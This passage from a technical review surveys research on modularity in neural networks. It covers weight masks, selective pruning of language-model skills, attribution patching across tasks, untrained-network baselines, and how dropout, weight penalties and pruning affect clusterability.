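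The results for classes were worse by the same measure, as the difference in damage between classes was smaller for clusters than for random sets in all 20 combinations. With the constructed images, clusters scored above their controls on average in 16 of 20 combinations, though mostly by modest margins. Hod and colleagues conclude that the clusters tend to perform coherent sub-tasks that don't correspond to classes. That is weaker evidence than a double dissociation, since every class may depend on the same sub-task.

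Redundancy could also explain some of the coherence, because near-copies of a neuron respond alike and tend to end up in the same cluster. To check this, Hod and colleagues trained networks without dropout or an L2 regularizer, which should contain fewer copies. The clusters in these networks remained more important than random sets of neurons under most clustering methods. The paper's figures for the constructed images are identical to those for ablation, apparently by mistake, so the result of that half of the check is unknown.

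They also trained networks on images of two half-width digits side by side, with the last digit of their sum as the correct answer. Nearly all the clusters in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one side of the image, more so than random groups did. Clustering can therefore find groups that do separate jobs when the input has obvious separate parts, at least in layers close to the input.

### Finding the weights that a task needs

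In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) start with a function and search for the weights responsible for it. They look at individual weights because two tasks can use the same neuron through different connections.

The search begins with a fully trained network, whose weights stay fixed from then on. Each weight w_i gets an adjustable number l_i, and the method proceeds as follows:

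1. Keep each weight with probability σ(l_i) = 1/(1 + e^(−l_i)), which starts at 0.9, and set it to zero otherwise.
2. Run the network on examples of one subtask and compute the loss, plus a penalty α(l₁ + l₂ + …) that favors removing weights.
3. Adjust the l_i to lower this total. A yes-or-no choice has no useful slope to follow, so the method makes the hard choice when it runs the network and uses the slope of a smooth approximation when it updates the l_i.
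4. At the end, keep the weights whose probability exceeds one half. They form the module for the subtask.

The mask can only keep or remove weights, because a mask that could also rescale them might build a new function instead of finding one that the network already had. If the penalty strength α is too small, the module keeps unnecessary weights and the overlap between tasks is exaggerated, while too large an α removes weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues increase α until a mask for the full task starts to hurt performance, then reduce it slightly.

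One can test a module for specialization and reuse. Specialization means that the network uses different modules for very different functions, and reuse means that it uses the same module whenever it performs the same function. To test specialization, one applies the mask for task A, which keeps only A's module. If the module is specialized, the network should still perform A but fail at task B. One also inverts the mask, which deletes A's module and keeps everything else, and the network should then perform B but fail at A.

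Csordás and colleagues trained feedforward networks, whose layers run once in order, and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. One set of networks learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input to specify the operation. Another learned to perform two separate additions, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. All the networks performed almost perfectly before masking. The table gives average accuracies after one task's module is deleted.

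| Tasks | Network | First module deleted: first task / second task | Second module deleted: first task / second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | Feedforward | 13% / 69% | 20% / 17% |
| Addition, multiplication | LSTM | 2% / 6% | 1% / 2% |
| a + b, c + d | Feedforward | 20% / 94% | 92% / 21% |
| a + b, c + d | LSTM | 2% / 100% | 99% / 2% |

Addition and multiplication are only partly separate. In the feedforward network, deleting the addition module leaves multiplication at 69%, but deleting the multiplication module, which has 3.8 times as many weights, ruins both tasks. In the LSTM, deleting either module impairs both tasks. Csordás and colleagues see some tendency to specialize, since the hidden layers share fewer weights than the input and output layers, but doubt it is enough to prevent interference.

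The two additions, by contrast, show a clear double dissociation, even though both modules do the same kind of calculation. A double dissociation therefore shows that two tasks use separate modules, but not that the modules do different things. The networks also failed the reuse test, because they learned addition twice. The method can detect sharing where it exists. When Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other, so that the hidden layers couldn't distinguish the pairs, the masks overlapped almost completely.

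One suggested reason the networks don't reuse modules is that it is hard to learn to send data from different places to one module and its results back to different places. Ordinary weights would have to do this routing without also changing how the network represents the data. Whether two tasks share weights then depends more on whether they share inputs and outputs than on how similar they are.

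Redundancy can hide a module's role. In a further test on the two additions, Csordás and colleagues deleted one pair's module from the hidden layers only, leaving the input and output layers intact. Accuracy was now around 90% on both additions, including the one whose hidden module was missing. The network seems to contain several subnetworks that can do that addition, and the mask had identified only one of them.

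SCAN is a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all kinds of command, then trained masks on restricted sets. One restricted set included "jump" on its own but none of its combinations with other words. If the network had a general rule for "twice", the mask would need to keep it for the other verbs, and it would still work for "jump". Instead, accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply, and in the LSTM the mask removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned separate weights for particular combinations. But the mask may instead have kept a smaller subnetwork that was good enough for the restricted set, and removed a general rule that the intact network does use.

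For image classification, they trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then tested it on all ten. To keep the comparison fair, they masked the output layer as they had for the full ten-class task. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in the much deeper ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes fell only a little. When the mask was trained without airplanes, the small network often labeled them as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

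So image classifiers can have weights that matter mainly for one class, even though the clusters that Hod and colleagues tested don't line up with classes. But the mask result probably overstates how separate the classes are. In the nine-class data, "airplane" is never the right answer, so a mask can lower the loss by removing weights that make the network more likely to answer "airplane". The search therefore favors masks that hurt performance on airplanes, and doesn't only remove weights that aren't needed for the other nine classes.

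### Removing a skill from a language model

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, test removal directly. They try to delete one ability from a trained model and keep the rest, using a method they call selective pruning. For each neuron they compute

score = importance on the forget data / (importance on the retain data + ε),

where importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation, and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. They permanently zero the 2% of feed-forward neurons (those in the MLP blocks) with the highest scores, recompute the scores, and repeat. Recomputing helps to catch neurons that take over from the deleted ones. Zeroing is less risky here than in many networks, because Pochinkov and Schoots find that most neurons are near zero on most inputs anyway.

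In their main experiment, the forget data were computer code and the retain data were general text with most code filtered out. They measured how often each model predicted the next word or symbol correctly. In the largest OPT model they tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, a 35% drop on code came with a 5% drop on general text, and an 80% drop on code came with a 20% drop on general text. The later losses on code came with proportionally larger losses on general text because the neurons removed first are the most specific to code, and the remaining ones contribute more to other text. The neurons are specialized, but the ability to predict code can't be removed cleanly, since performance on general text falls substantially while performance on code is still well above zero.

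Narrower targets were easier to separate. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, pruning an image classifier reduced its accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to 0%, while its accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. When the target was mushrooms, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3.0% on mushrooms and from 89.8% to 89.5% on the other classes. However, a single class is a much narrower target than the ability to write code, and an average over the other classes can hide serious damage to one of them.

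Pochinkov and Schoots did not test how quickly a pruned language model could relearn to code. A model that recovers after brief retraining may have kept most of the relevant knowledge and lost only the connections that used it. They also note that their method needs a dataset that represents the unwanted skill well, and such a dataset is often unavailable.

### A checklist for clean removal

To claim that deleting a module cleanly removes its function, a researcher should show four things:

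1. **The module is necessary for its function.** Performance on that function falls to the level of guessing, or to that of a model that never learned it. The result should not depend on one choice of replacement activations, and no duplicate elsewhere in the network should be able to take over.
2. **The rest of the network is enough for everything else.** The tests should cover closely related skills, where overlap is most likely, and report the worst drop as well as the average.
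3. **A random module of equal size is a worse target.** Deleting random groups with the same number and type of parts, from the same layers, should harm the function much less. Otherwise the function may simply be fragile.
4. **The result holds on held-out data.** Someone who searches through thousands of neurons will find some that look specific by chance, so the examples used to find the module can't also serve to test it. Li and Subramani, for instance, select parts using 1,000 examples of each task and measure the damage on 200 others.

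## Do ordinary networks form modules without being asked to?

Networks trained without a modularity term in the loss tend to have little structural modularity. For example, Filan and colleagues' unregularized digit classifiers were only slightly more clusterable than their shuffled copies. The evidence for functional specialization is considerably stronger. It comes mainly from vision networks and language models, and most of it uses ablation.

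### Faces and objects in vision networks

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained some networks to recognize faces, some to recognize objects, and some to do both. The networks trained on only one task performed poorly on the other, which suggests that the two tasks need different features. When the researchers ablated filters in a network trained on both, they found separate systems for faces and objects, even though nothing in the architecture had reserved filters for either task. Other visual categories separated to varying degrees, so the result doesn't hold for every pair of categories.

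The two sets of labels might have encouraged this split. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes a network trained without labels to distinguish views of one image from views of other images. Some of its units still responded selectively to faces and others to scenes, and setting each group's activations to zero impaired recognition in a different way. Because the network had not learned to name categories, the researchers added a readout that sorts images into them. The result therefore concerns the information that this readout takes from each group of units.

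### Early work on transformers

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) applied a similar idea to language models. The researchers first found that individual neurons mainly specialize in one function. They then partitioned the neurons into groups, as in a mixture-of-experts model, and found that neurons with the same specialty were concentrated in certain groups. Perturbing the activations of such a group significantly affected its function. The grouping settled early in training, before the functions of individual neurons did.

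A year later, pruning experiments by Pochinkov and Schoots gave less clear evidence of modules, because removing a model's ability to predict code also harmed its performance on general text.

### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Han and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 46 tasks in four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning (20, covering arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). They grouped the tasks this way because neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network of brain regions, although for many of the tasks nobody has directly measured which regions respond. They tested six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. All six had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests.

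To find the neurons behind each task, they used attribution patching, a fast way to estimate what would happen if one ablated every neuron separately. It works as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. After "The keys on the table" the next word should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is".
2. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activation at the last position before the answer.
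3. Compute the margin, which is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is", and use calculus to find how steeply the margin changes with each neuron's activation.
4. Give each neuron the score

   attribution = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the other prompt) × slope of the margin.

5. Add up the scores over all the prompt pairs for the task, and keep the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals.

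If a neuron has an activation of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the margin, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores zero if it detects the plural but has no influence on the verb, or if it strongly influences the verb but has the same activation on both prompts.

Scoring all the neurons takes two runs of the model and one backward pass. Ablating them one by one would take over a million runs per prompt, even in the smallest of the six models. The faster method treats the margin as a linear function of each activation, so its scores are approximate.

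Han and colleagues kept the top 1,311 to 2,523 neurons for each task, depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. This means that two tasks from the same domain shared roughly 23% of their top neurons, and two from different domains roughly 6%. Random sets of this size would share only 0.1%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

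The researchers also grouped the tasks by overlap, without using the domain labels. The groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### What the ablations did

Han and colleagues used ablations to test whether neurons found with one task also matter for another. They took the top neurons for a source task, ran the model on a target task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on the target's other prompt. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy on the target fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks shared a domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not.

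| Domain | Overlap within domain / with other domains | Drop on the domain's other tasks | Drop on other domains when this domain's neurons are ablated | Drop on this domain when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% / 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% / 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% / 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% / 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

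Language comes closest to a double dissociation. Ablating the language neurons hardly affects the reasoning tasks, and vice versa. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the differences follow the same pattern but are not statistically significant in either direction.

The average of 25.9 points is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks but supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within a domain, or about two thirds. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. The formal domain also includes closely related tasks, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two written as words.

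The researchers asked a model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Zeroing the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons instead produced grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is a single example, but it shows the kind of failure that the accuracy figures reflect.

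The neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, and only language has many in the early layers. The groups are therefore not separate regions of the network. Han and colleagues did not measure how strongly the groups connect to one another, so their result concerns functional specialization and does not establish whether the groups are also structural modules.

### Could the prompts alone produce the pattern?

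Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, such as words for people and feelings in social tasks or objects and materials in physical ones, so overlapping neurons might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this by grouping the tasks by prompt similarity. The best of their four similarity measures, which used a model trained to represent sentence meaning, matched the domains with an index of only 0.39. Simple word statistics reached 0.12, and one of the tested models' own input vectors reached 0.04. Sharing a domain still predicted neuron overlap after they adjusted for each similarity measure, but the estimated effect was much smaller with the sentence model (0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47).

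These controls address the prompts' meaning better than their format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples followed by a choice between two answers, such as "floats" or "sinks". Attribution covers only the position just before the answer, where a shared format could easily engage the same neurons. Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because arithmetic tasks share neurons whether the problems use digits or words.

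The researchers also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, an older model with 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3 to 9% of the reasoning pairs. The reasoning score was below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 tended to prefer the same answer to both prompts. Its overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 4.3 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.57.

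So the prompts do not produce the full pattern in every model. GPT-2 is weaker evidence that the pattern depends on the ability to reason, because a model that barely distinguishes the two prompts in a pair probably gets noisy attribution scores. Rankings based on noisy scores would overlap little however the model was organized.

### From selective damage to modules

Attribution patching gives a score of zero to any neuron with the same activation on both prompts, however much the task depends on it. A neuron that signals "this is an addition problem" would be equally active on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so the method would miss it. It would also miss much of the general machinery that reads the prompt and retains information, which is where one would expect different domains to share most. The main ablation experiment can't reveal these neurons either, because replacing an activation with its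 value on the other prompt changes nothing if the two are equal. The analysis also leaves out attention heads.

The separation between domains also depends on the cutoff. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap is 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, a ratio of only 1.4. The ratio would fall somewhat anyway, since larger sets drawn from the same network overlap more by chance. But ablation also became less selective. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, Han and colleagues found that ablating the top 0.1% lowered accuracy by 18.3 points within a domain and 2.0 across domains, while ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points. The most specialized neurons account for part of each ability, and neurons further down the ranking serve several domains.

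The main experiment also did not remove any ability completely. The models started at 81 to 85% accuracy on average, so even the formal tasks, which dropped 32 points, stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing. And the ablation was harsh, a dose of −1 on Ahmad and colleagues' scale, which pushes the model toward the wrong answer. The table compares this dose with mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B, giving the drops within each domain in percentage points.

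| Domain | Activation from the other prompt | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The damage still falls mainly on the intended domain, and the average drop in other domains stays below one point when the top 0.1% of neurons are set to their mean values or to zero. But the model keeps nearly all of the ability these neurons were supposed to support, so the remaining neurons either already provide most of it or can take over. Removing the ability completely would require deleting many more neurons, and the 5% results suggest that this would harm other domains.

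### Circuits for form and for function

The neurons that influence a task may not be enough to perform it. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, therefore looked for circuits, small sets of connections that can do the task while the rest of the model receives misleading input. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on five formal tasks, which concern the form of language (such as making a verb agree with its subject), and five functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

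They ranked the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks by a refined form of attribution patching, then added connections to the circuit in that order. Everything outside the circuit carried activations from the other prompt. If m is the full model's score on the task, m₀ its score when it receives only the other prompt, and m_C the score with the circuit, then

faithfulness = (m_C − m₀)/(m − m₀).

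For example, if m = 4 and m₀ = −4, a circuit that scores 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.8/8 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues stopped at the smallest circuit that reached 0.85. These circuits contained on average 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections, depending on the task.

If models had one network for linguistic form, the formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with the functional ones. The median overlap was 15% between two formal circuits and 11% between a formal and a functional circuit, a small difference. The median between two functional circuits was also 11%. Grouping the tasks by overlap did not separate the formal tasks from the functional ones.

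Han and colleagues object that the "functional" category combines several kinds of reasoning that the brain handles separately. That could explain why functional circuits overlap so little with one another, but not why formal circuits overlap with functional circuits almost as much as with other formal circuits. In the 46-task study, language neurons overlapped with those of other domains by only 1.0%.

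A likely reason for the difference is the size of the parts. Hanna and colleagues treat a whole MLP block as one unit, so two tasks that use different neurons in the same block can still share its connections. Li and Subramani's ablations showed the same dependence on the size of the parts. But the models also differ in size and training, and neither study separates these explanations.

Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks, and this test did show a division. Formal circuits did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse was true of functional circuits. Counting shared connections treats them all as equally important, so two circuits with a modest overlap can still share the connections that matter most.

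### Overlap before any training

It's impossible to tell from a trained model alone how much of its overlap comes from training. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model from scratch and repeated the attribution analysis at every step, starting from the random initial weights. They used eight language, four physical and two social tasks, but none on formal reasoning. For each task, they kept the top 1% of neurons (983) and measured overlap as the fraction of these neurons that were shared.

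Before training, two of the tasks shared 15.3% of their neurons. Both test whether a noun agrees with a word like "this" or "these", one with regular plurals (boy, boys) and the other with irregular ones (axis, axes). This overlap is about 3.6 times Li and Li's baseline of 4.2%, which is the average overlap, one step into training, between each of these tasks and a third, in which an adjective comes before the noun ("this bad dish"). Two random sets of neurons would share 1%, so the ratio depends a good deal on the choice of baseline.

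The wording of the prompts may explain why two tasks could overlap in an untrained network. In both tasks, the prompts in a pair end in different words, such as "that" and "those", and the same few words recur across the two tasks. Even with random weights, some neurons respond more than others to a particular change of word, and those neurons would score highly on both tasks. In the third task, both prompts end in the same adjective, so the contrast reaches the last position less directly. This explanation may be incomplete, because the number of top neurons in the first layer barely changed when Li and Li inserted a random word before the noun. They leave the conflict between their experiments unresolved.

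In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) showed an untrained image network images of faces and 15 other classes and found neurons that responded selectively to faces. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* describes earlier reports that networks with random weights can support some image classification. Finding neurons selective for a category is therefore not enough to show that training has built a module for it.

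Overlap between similar tasks in language models therefore needs to be compared with an untrained baseline, much as an n-cut needs to be compared with shuffled networks. Three of the eight language tasks in the 46-task study are the same kinds of agreement task that Li and Li compared, and several of the arithmetic tasks are close variants. Some of the overlap within these domains may arise because the network would process similar prompts similarly even without training. Randomly initialized copies of the six large models would be a better control than GPT-2, which is trained and has a different architecture. This problem affects the ablation results less, because an untrained model has no real accuracy to lose.

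Li and Li also found that the overlap between their two closest tasks rose during training, from 14% after one step to 54% after 85 steps, with much of the increase coming in two sudden jumps. Only 10 to 22% of the neurons in a task's set at step 85 had been in that set at step 1. Li and Li put more weight on their finding that 53 to 79% of the final neurons already had positive attribution at step 1. But about half of all neurons would have positive attribution if the signs were random, so the lower end of that range is little evidence that the final neurons had a head start.

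The four physical tasks showed almost no grouping. They overlapped with one another about as much as with tasks from other domains (median ratio 1.02). The model was also barely improving on these tasks. This fits the GPT-2 result and the view that the reasoning domains separate only as a model learns to reason.

Interference may still explain why models separate language, physical and social reasoning. Han and colleagues had suggested that domains separate because this prevents interference between them. Li and Li reply that interference can't be the origin of a division that exists before learning. But at random weights, they mainly found that two nearly identical tasks share neurons. They did not find that the three domains were already separate.

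The preprint is based on two training runs of one small model, and the factor of 3.6 comes from a single pair of tasks. The overlap after one step was almost the same in both runs (14.0% and 14.2%), so the measurement seems repeatable. But the runs differ in numerical precision and perhaps in other settings, and Li and Li have not tested whether the early overlap generalizes to other grammatical constructions. Their results are enough reason for future studies of overlap to include an untrained control, but they can't be used to estimate how much of the 12.9% overlap in much larger models was present from the start.

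## Do dropout, weight decay and pruning make networks more modular?

Engineers use dropout and weight penalties to reduce overfitting, and pruning to shrink networks. All three change which connections a network relies on, so they might also make it more modular. Filan and colleagues tested this in image classifiers and found that pruning lowers the n-cut, but mostly because any sparse network is easier to divide. Dropout makes fully connected networks more clusterable than the same networks with shuffled weights, while weight penalties have inconsistent effects.

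### What each technique does to the weights

At each training step, dropout sets each neuron's activation to zero with probability p. The finished network uses all its neurons. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of Filan and colleagues' study, gives a reason to expect dropout to make networks less modular. Any input to a neuron may disappear, so it is safer for the neuron to spread its weight over many earlier neurons than to depend on a few.

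L1 and L2 penalties shrink weights differently. With penalty strength λ, L1 pulls every nonzero weight w toward zero with the same force, λ, while L2 pulls with a force of 2λ|w|, which fades as the weight shrinks. L1 therefore drives many weights to almost exactly zero, while L2 tends to leave them small. L2 also favors spreading weight across connections, because two connections of weight 0.5 add half as much to the L2 penalty as one connection of weight 1, but the same amount to the L1 penalty. One might therefore expect L1 to help modules form and L2 to preserve many weak connections between groups.

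Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to an L2 penalty. The two differ somewhat under Adam, the training algorithm that Filan and colleagues used, because Adam rescales the update for each weight.

For pruning, Filan and colleagues first trained each network until it had nearly converged. They then removed the smallest weights in stages while training continued, starting at 50% and ending at 90%. The schedule was cubic:

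share removed = 0.9 − 0.4(1 − t)³,

where t runs from 0 to 1 over the pruning phase. Halfway through, 85% of the weights are already gone, and the network has the remaining time to adjust to losing the last 5%. Filan and colleagues chose pruning because pressure to minimize connections plausibly causes modularity in biological networks. But magnitude pruning removes a weight only because it is small, whichever neurons it connects.

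### Why sparsity alone does not produce modules

Suppose each layer has 256 neurons and pruning leaves a random 10% of the connections between layers. Each neuron then connects to about 26 neurons in the next layer. Each of those connects to about 26 more, so even in this sparse network, a neuron can influence about 93% of the neurons two layers later and practically all of them three layers later.

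The same number of connections could form ten isolated groups, each with about 26 neurons per layer and every possible connection inside the group. This network would be just as sparse and have an n-cut of zero. Pruning therefore makes modules possible, but whether they form depends on which connections remain.

### Fully connected networks

Filan and colleagues trained five networks for each condition on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. They used a dropout rate of 0.5 and a strength of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for L1 and L2 regularization. The table gives average n-cuts for 12 groups and accuracy on test images.

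| Training | MNIST n-cut: trained / shuffled | Accuracy | Fashion-MNIST n-cut: trained / shuffled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 10.02 / 10.17 | 98.0% | 9.88 / 10.08 | 89.1% |
| Dropout | 9.97 / 10.30 | 98.0% | 9.70 / 10.05 | 87.2% |
| L1 | 9.06 / 6.50 | 97.9% | 8.41 / 7.21 | 88.0% |
| L2 | 9.64 / 9.39 | 98.0% | 9.47 / 9.19 | 87.9% |
| Pruning | 8.88 / 9.18 | 98.4% | 8.69 / 9.03 | 89.4% |
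| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 / 9.25 | 97.9% | 8.11 / 9.13 | 86.7% |
| Pruning and L1 | 10.06 / 2.72 | 98.1% | 9.94 / 4.59 | 88.7% |
| Pruning and L2 | 8.34 / 8.60 | 98.2% | 8.52 / 8.75 | 89.2% |

On MNIST, pruning without a regularizer lowers the n-cut of the trained networks by 1.14 and that of their shuffled versions by 0.98. About 86% of the improvement therefore comes from having fewer and less even weights, regardless of how they are arranged. The gap between the trained networks and their shuffled versions grows only from 0.14 to 0.30, compared with 0.33 to 0.90 with dropout.

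Dropout also made pruned MNIST networks more clusterable when they were divided into four groups instead of 12. It lowered their average n-cut from 2.000 to 1.840, while the shuffles' average stayed at about 2.04. All ten networks trained with dropout were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffles, compared with seven of ten without it. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports a larger effect on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10. Without dropout, only one of ten pruned networks was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of them. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Accuracy was about 42% either way, so these networks had not learned the task well.

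Dropout also affects which connections survive pruning. Shuffling only the nonzero weights keeps the surviving connections in place but changes their weights. In the MNIST networks trained with dropout, this gives an average n-cut of about 1.90 for four groups, about two thirds of the way from the full shuffles to the trained networks. In the networks trained without dropout, the same shuffle averages 2.07, slightly worse than a full shuffle. Their surviving connections are arranged no more modularly than random ones, and their low n-cut before shuffling depends on where the large weights sit among those connections.

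Nobody has established why dropout has this effect. Dropout may cause a network to form several partly independent copies of the same calculation. If few connections link the copies, the network will divide well into groups, even though those groups do similar jobs.

The results for L1 are harder to interpret. After pruning, the L1 networks trained on MNIST have an n-cut of 10.06, nearly as high as before training, while shuffled versions of them average only 2.72. L1 probably leaves so few non-negligible weights that shuffling them breaks the network into nearly disconnected pieces, which gives a very low n-cut. In the trained network, the same weights have to form paths from the input pixels to the output, so they keep the network connected. If so, the gap between trained and shuffled networks is little evidence about modularity.

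The effect of L1 also depends on the task. Filan and colleagues trained networks to compute 512 polynomials of two numbers, many of which share terms such as x²y². With L1 and pruning, all five networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles. Their average n-cut was 6.67, compared with 8.47 for the shuffles. But their test error was about eight times that of pruned networks trained without a penalty.

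### Is it the training or the learning?

Training might make a network more clusterable either because it updates the weights many times or because the network learns to classify its data. To separate these explanations, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. This data has no pattern to learn, so a network can do better than chance only by memorizing the examples.

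Networks trained on 60,000 random images stayed at 10% accuracy, the level expected from guessing. Without dropout, their n-cut averaged 10.29 before pruning, within the range for untrained networks. Pruning lowered it to 9.34, but shuffled versions of the pruned networks averaged 9.33. Training for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 20 made no difference. Updating the weights was therefore not enough to make these networks clusterable, and pruning lowered their n-cut only by making them sparser.

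Filan and colleagues then reduced the dataset to 3,000 random images, trained for longer and showed the images in the same order on every pass. All ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels. After pruning, their average n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffles, and each network had a lower n-cut than every one of its shuffles. Networks trained with dropout reached an average accuracy of only 21%, and six of the ten had a lower n-cut than all their shuffles. Dropout therefore doesn't help if it prevents the network from fitting its data.

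The networks that memorized random labels were about as clusterable as those that learned to recognize digits, which had an n-cut of 8.88 after pruning without dropout. A network can therefore become more clusterable than shuffled versions of itself just by storing arbitrary associations. This makes it harder to interpret clusters as signs of meaningful subtasks, because random labels have none.

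### Convolutional networks

Pruning had much less effect on the modularity of convolutional networks. Filan and colleagues tested a small network with three convolutional layers of 64 channels, and a version of VGG, which is much deeper. The table again gives averages for 12 groups.

| Training | Small network on MNIST: trained / shuffled | Accuracy | VGG on CIFAR-10: trained / shuffled | Accuracy |
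|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 10.69 / 10.67 | 99.2% | 8.19 / 3.82 | 88.2% |
| Dropout | 10.69 / 10.70 | 99.4% | 8.84 / 8.28 | 89.6% |
| L1 | 10.31 / 5.30 | 99.1% | 5.29 / 2.07 | 87.1% |
| L2 | 8.05 / 10.25 | 99.1% | 8.55 / 2.10 | 89.9% |
| Dropout and L2 | – | – | 8.36 / 8.25 | 89.8% |
| Pruning | 10.46 / 10.03 | 99.3% | 8.13 / 3.60 | 90.9% |
| Pruning and dropout | 10.27 / 10.07 | 99.3% | 6.34 / 7.98 | 90.5% |
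| Pruning and L1 | 9.31 / 3.05 | 99.1% | 4.70 / 0.74 | 88.1% |
| Pruning and L2 | 10.75 / 9.76 | 99.2% | 8.70 / 1.73 | 90.8% |
| Pruning, dropout and L2 | – | – | 6.14 / 7.99 | 90.2% |

None of the pruned small networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffles, on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST. Pruning may change their n-cut so little partly because each edge in the graph represents a 3 × 3 block of weights. If pruning removed 90% of the weights at random, about 61% of the blocks would still have at least one weight, so the graph of channels would remain dense. This doesn't explain why many of the trained networks were less clusterable than their shuffles.

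By contrast, L2 produces the most clusterable small networks relative to their shuffles before pruning, but pruning leaves them less clusterable than their shuffles. The same happens on Fashion-MNIST, where the n-cut is 9.30 before pruning, against 10.58 for the shuffles, and 10.45 afterward, against 9.98. The low initial n-cuts may reflect only a few nearly detached channels. Filan and colleagues conclude that L1 and L2 sometimes produce spuriously clusterable networks and sometimes remarkably unclusterable ones.

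VGG trained with both pruning and dropout is the clearest success. Each of the five networks is more clusterable than all of its shuffles, and about 53% of a typical group's weight is on connections to other groups, compared with 66% in the shuffles. Accuracy is only 0.4 points lower than with pruning alone. Dropout without pruning leaves VGG less clusterable than its shuffles, so both techniques seem necessary in this case.

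Filan and colleagues also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. VGG-16, VGG-19 and the three ResNets were each more modular than all 100 of their shuffled versions, and Inception-V3 was more modular than all but one of its shuffled versions.

| Network | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 70.8% |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 70.9% |
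| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 68.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 74.8% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 77.6% |

The differences are consistent but small, especially in the more accurate networks. There was only one copy of each network and no differently trained version to compare it with, so the results can't show which part of the training caused the differences.

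### Recovering a known structure

In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) asked whether pruning can reveal a task's structure when the researcher already knows that structure. They began with Boolean functions, which map true-or-false inputs to true-or-false outputs. In one function, two outputs depend only on the first two inputs, and the other two depend only on the last two inputs.

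Ordinary training with a small L2 penalty did not produce this separation. To measure how strongly an input connects to an output, Patil and colleagues multiplied the absolute weights along each path between them and added up the products. In networks with two or three hidden layers, paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were not significantly weaker than paths between related ones. The networks still gave the right answers, so the irrelevant paths must have canceled each other out or had no effect on the answers.

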